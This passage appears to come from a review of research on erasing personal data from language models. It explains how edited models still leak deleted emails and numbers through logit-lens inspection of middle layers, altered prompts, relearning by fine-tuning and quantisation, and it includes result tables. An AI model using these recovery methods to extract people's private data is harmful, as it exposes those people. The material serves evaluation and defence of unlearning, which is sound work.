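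Much of the leakage seems to remain after MPNC. On Qwen2.5-7B, average MRR fell from 0.62 to 0.43, which could mean that more than 40% of the correct tokens still ranked first. But the model may not have needed to memorise some of those tokens. In the researchers' example record, the part of the email address before the @ is the person's first name and surname, and the questions ask about people by name, so a model could get such tokens right for someone it had never read about.

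The study also traced where the answers form. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correct tokens began to rise in rank around layer 14 of 32. The model's internal states for the same question in different languages were most similar at about the same depth. But most of the neurons MPNC selected were in the final layers.

Nazare and colleagues also found that the model's internal states for translations of the same passage are most similar in the middle layers. They suggest that an edit may remove the path from this shared state to an answer in one language but leave the state intact. They cite earlier work in which facts removed from a model in English usually survived in Spanish or Chinese. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it on an edited model.

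### Reading the middle layers

Someone with the model's weights can inspect those middle layers directly with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the state after any layer. This often gives meaningful token scores.

A token can disappear from the output and stay readable in an earlier layer because the residual stream is a running sum. For example, suppose the score of "kestrel" in a 32-layer model is 6 after layer 16, 11 after layer 24 and 14 at the end, while no other token scores above 9. An edit to the last few layers then subtracts 16 from the score of "kestrel", so it ends at −2. The model no longer writes the address, but nothing has changed up to layer 24, where "kestrel" still has the highest score.

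Edits near the output are the most likely to leave traces of the data, because most of the network still works as it did before. DEPN, applied to BERT, and Hakimi and colleagues' method, applied to OLMo-7B, both made most of their edits in the top layers, which are nearest the output.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, were the first to use this weakness to test edited models. They removed facts from GPT-J and Llama-2 with methods such as ROME, which preceded MEMIT and edits one fact at a time. They then checked whether the removed answer was among 20 candidates obtained from the edited model.

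Patil and colleagues have good reasons for allowing 20 candidates instead of one. An attacker may be able to try several passwords, or harass someone at several possible addresses. And a person who asks a developer to delete their address would hardly be satisfied if it still appeared on a short list of candidates.

The removed answer was among the 20 candidates in 38% of cases when the candidates came from the middle layers, and in 29% when they came from the model's responses to reworded prompts. Patil and colleagues then changed the editing method so that it also removed the answer from the middle layers. This reduced the success rate of the middle-layer attack from 38% to 2.4% without further damage to the model's other knowledge. But the new method gave less protection against attacks it was not designed for. Adding reworded prompts to the edit did not protect against rewording unless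 the edit was strong enough to damage other knowledge.

These percentages may not apply to personal data, because Patil and colleagues tested ordinary facts. One of their example answers is "Spain", which would often appear on a list of 20 countries even if the model had forgotten the fact. A list of 20 guesses is much less likely to include the right phone number by chance. A phone number also consists of several tokens, and an attacker would need to recover all of them in the right order.

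### Inspecting models edited with REVS

Ashuach and colleagues applied a stricter version of the test to personal data, checking both the 100 highest-scoring and the 100 lowest-scoring tokens at every layer. The lowest scores matter because an edit that pushes a token to the bottom of the list can make it as easy to identify as leaving it at the top.

They also repeated the inspection after inserting random characters into the prompts. The table gives the capped rank scores for REVS. For the inspection tests, the score comes from the layer in which the target was easiest to find:

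| Model and data | Output only | Any layer | Any layer, altered prompt, before the edit | Any layer, altered prompt, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, planted social security numbers | 98.9 | 98.9 | 92.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, organic email addresses | 59.7 | 59.7 | 36.6 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, organic web addresses | 78.2 | 78.2 | 36.0 | 79.8 |
| GPT-J, planted social security numbers | 99.95 | 99.1 | 26.5 | 99.0 |
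| GPT-J, organic email addresses | 97.2 | 81.1 | 44.2 | 82.6 |

On Llama-3-8B, the scores for the output and for all layers are the same, so using the logit lens on the middle layers revealed nothing that wasn't already in the output. REVS probably does well here because it edits more than just the layers near the output.

GPT-J's email addresses are less well protected. If every address were either well hidden or the model's first choice, about 3% could still be recovered from the output, but 19% could be read in at least one layer. Testing only the output would have missed most of that 19%.

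The altered prompts were a weak test for the numbers planted in Llama-3-8B. Prompts with random characters failed to recover most of these numbers even before the edit, so the score of 100 afterwards adds little evidence that the edit worked. Altered prompts recovered the organic addresses more easily, and the edit made a clear difference for those.

Two methods that fine-tune the model to forget, RMU and NPO-KL, did worse on web addresses than no edit. With altered prompts, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 36.0 without an edit to about 14 after either method, so these edits made the data easier to find inside the model. Results for RMU varied widely between runs, but the drop is still a reason to test an edited model with more than the original prompts.

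Ashuach and colleagues combine three inspection tests into a single resistance score, which makes REVS look better than the individual results do. The third test, which looks for tokens whose scores change most from one layer to the next, hardly works even on unedited models. Resistance to this test before editing is already 96.8 for Llama-3-8B's social security numbers and 91.2 for its email addresses. Including it raises the combined score for edited models. For Llama-3-8B's email addresses, the combined score after editing is 72.0, compared with 59.7 for the logit lens alone.

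Ashuach and colleagues also tested the two best defences from Patil and colleagues. One of these, Head-Projection, scored 82.6 on GPT-J's email addresses when all layers counted, slightly above REVS, but only 3.1 on the numbers planted in Llama-3-8B. A defence against inspection can therefore work well on one model and fail on another, at least with the settings used in these tests.

Even a perfect score with the logit lens would not prove that the data is gone. The logit lens detects information only if it already takes the form of token scores. A middle layer could represent the address along a different direction, which later layers would normally convert into "kestrel". REVS might block that conversion but leave the earlier representation in place, where a probe trained on the model's internal states might still find it. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test REVS with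 probes.

Inspection matters most when a developer publishes the weights. Shaaban and Elmahallawy do not test JEPA-PRUNE against it because they assume an attacker who can only send prompts and see the responses. That assumption is reasonable for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. When the weights are public, an edit can reveal what it removed, as Sun and colleagues showed.

### Further training

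Fine-tuning an edited model on new text can bring back removed data, even if the new text does not contain it. Researchers call this relearning. It can happen without an attacker, because many organisations routinely fine-tune models that others have released. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed that models fine-tuned to forget data can relearn it. In one experiment, they used TOFU, a set of question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. They trained a small model, Phi-1.5, in reverse on 200 of these pairs to make it forget them. They then fine-tuned it on some of the same pairs, leaving out every pair that mentioned a particular book by each author. After this, the model could again name books that were missing from the new training text.

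In the second experiment, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels and then made it forget them by training it on altered versions of the text. When they next fine-tuned it on passages that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger", it began to give her name again.

In both experiments, relearning recovered the missing names or titles more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. Recovery became harder as the unlearning went further. More relearning didn't always help, and on TOFU the success rate fell after 40 training steps.

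The TOFU result is the more convincing of the two because the authors and books in TOFU are invented, so the earlier fine-tuning is the only likely source of the titles. Llama-2's pretraining data, however, almost certainly mentioned Hermione Granger many times, so any text about her friends might lead the model to produce her name again.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* attributes relearning mainly to related subject matter in the new text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that shared subject matter plays only a limited role and that similar sentence structure matters more. In its experiments, making the sentence structures in the text to be forgotten less uniform consistently reduced relearning. The model also forgot faster and lost less of its general ability.

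If structure is the main cause, personal data may be especially easy to relearn. Email headers, signatures and medical forms repeat the same layout for thousands of people. A company that fine-tunes an edited model on its own emails would therefore train it on a lot of text structured like the text the edit was meant to suppress.

None of these experiments used neuron editing. Shaaban and Elmahallawy list further fine-tuning as an untested risk for JEPA-PRUNE. Wu and colleagues don't report testing it for DEPN, nor do Ashuach and colleagues for REVS.

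Further training could undo a neuron edit. Zeroing a neuron's output weights leaves its key in FF1 intact, so the neuron still fires on the same inputs, and training can give it a new output vector. Training on other people's emails can't teach the model "kestrel83", but the address could return if it survived elsewhere in the network and the edit removed only something that its recall depended on.

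For example, suppose a shared neuron fires whenever an email address should come next, and neurons in later layers combine its output with the name "Varkonda" to produce "kestrel83". Zeroing the shared neuron stops the leak. But fine-tuning on any large set of emails would tend to restore that neuron's function, and the later neurons could then produce the address again.

DEPN's edits may be particularly easy to reverse with other people's data because its voting procedure favours neurons that many records share. An edit that removed the record-specific neurons would be harder to reverse this way.

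To check whether the data can be recovered, a researcher could fine-tune the edited model on similar records about other people and then repeat the original leakage test. The researcher would also need a control model that had never seen the deleted records. Otherwise, they could mistake better guessing of addresses for recovery of the deleted data.

### Compression

Developers often compress a model by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) shows that this can reverse unlearning. In one example, a model that seemed to have forgotten the target text regained about 89% of the knowledge after quantisation.

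Compressing a model after unlearning can restore the deleted text because compression rounds the weights. Unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities usually change its weights very little. If a weight changes from 0.312 to 0.327 and the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.3. If this happens to most of the weights, the compressed model is nearly the same as a compressed copy of the original, including its memory of the deleted text.

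Zeroing a neuron sets its output weights to exactly zero, which most compressed formats can store, so edits by DEPN and JEPA-PRUNE will probably survive quantisation. REVS makes large changes to a limited number of output vectors, and most of those changes should survive too.

Compressing the edited model is more likely to undo edits made with MEMIT and PME, because these methods make small changes to all the output vectors in a layer. PME also spreads its edit over nearly all the layers, which could make each change even smaller. PME's strong results on GPT-J may therefore not hold for a compressed copy.

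These predictions are inferred from how the methods change the weights. None of the tests of DEPN, REVS or JEPA-PRUNE described here included quantisation, which Shaaban and Elmahallawy name as a risk alongside further fine-tuning. A developer could easily check the predictions by quantising the edited model and running the same leakage test again.
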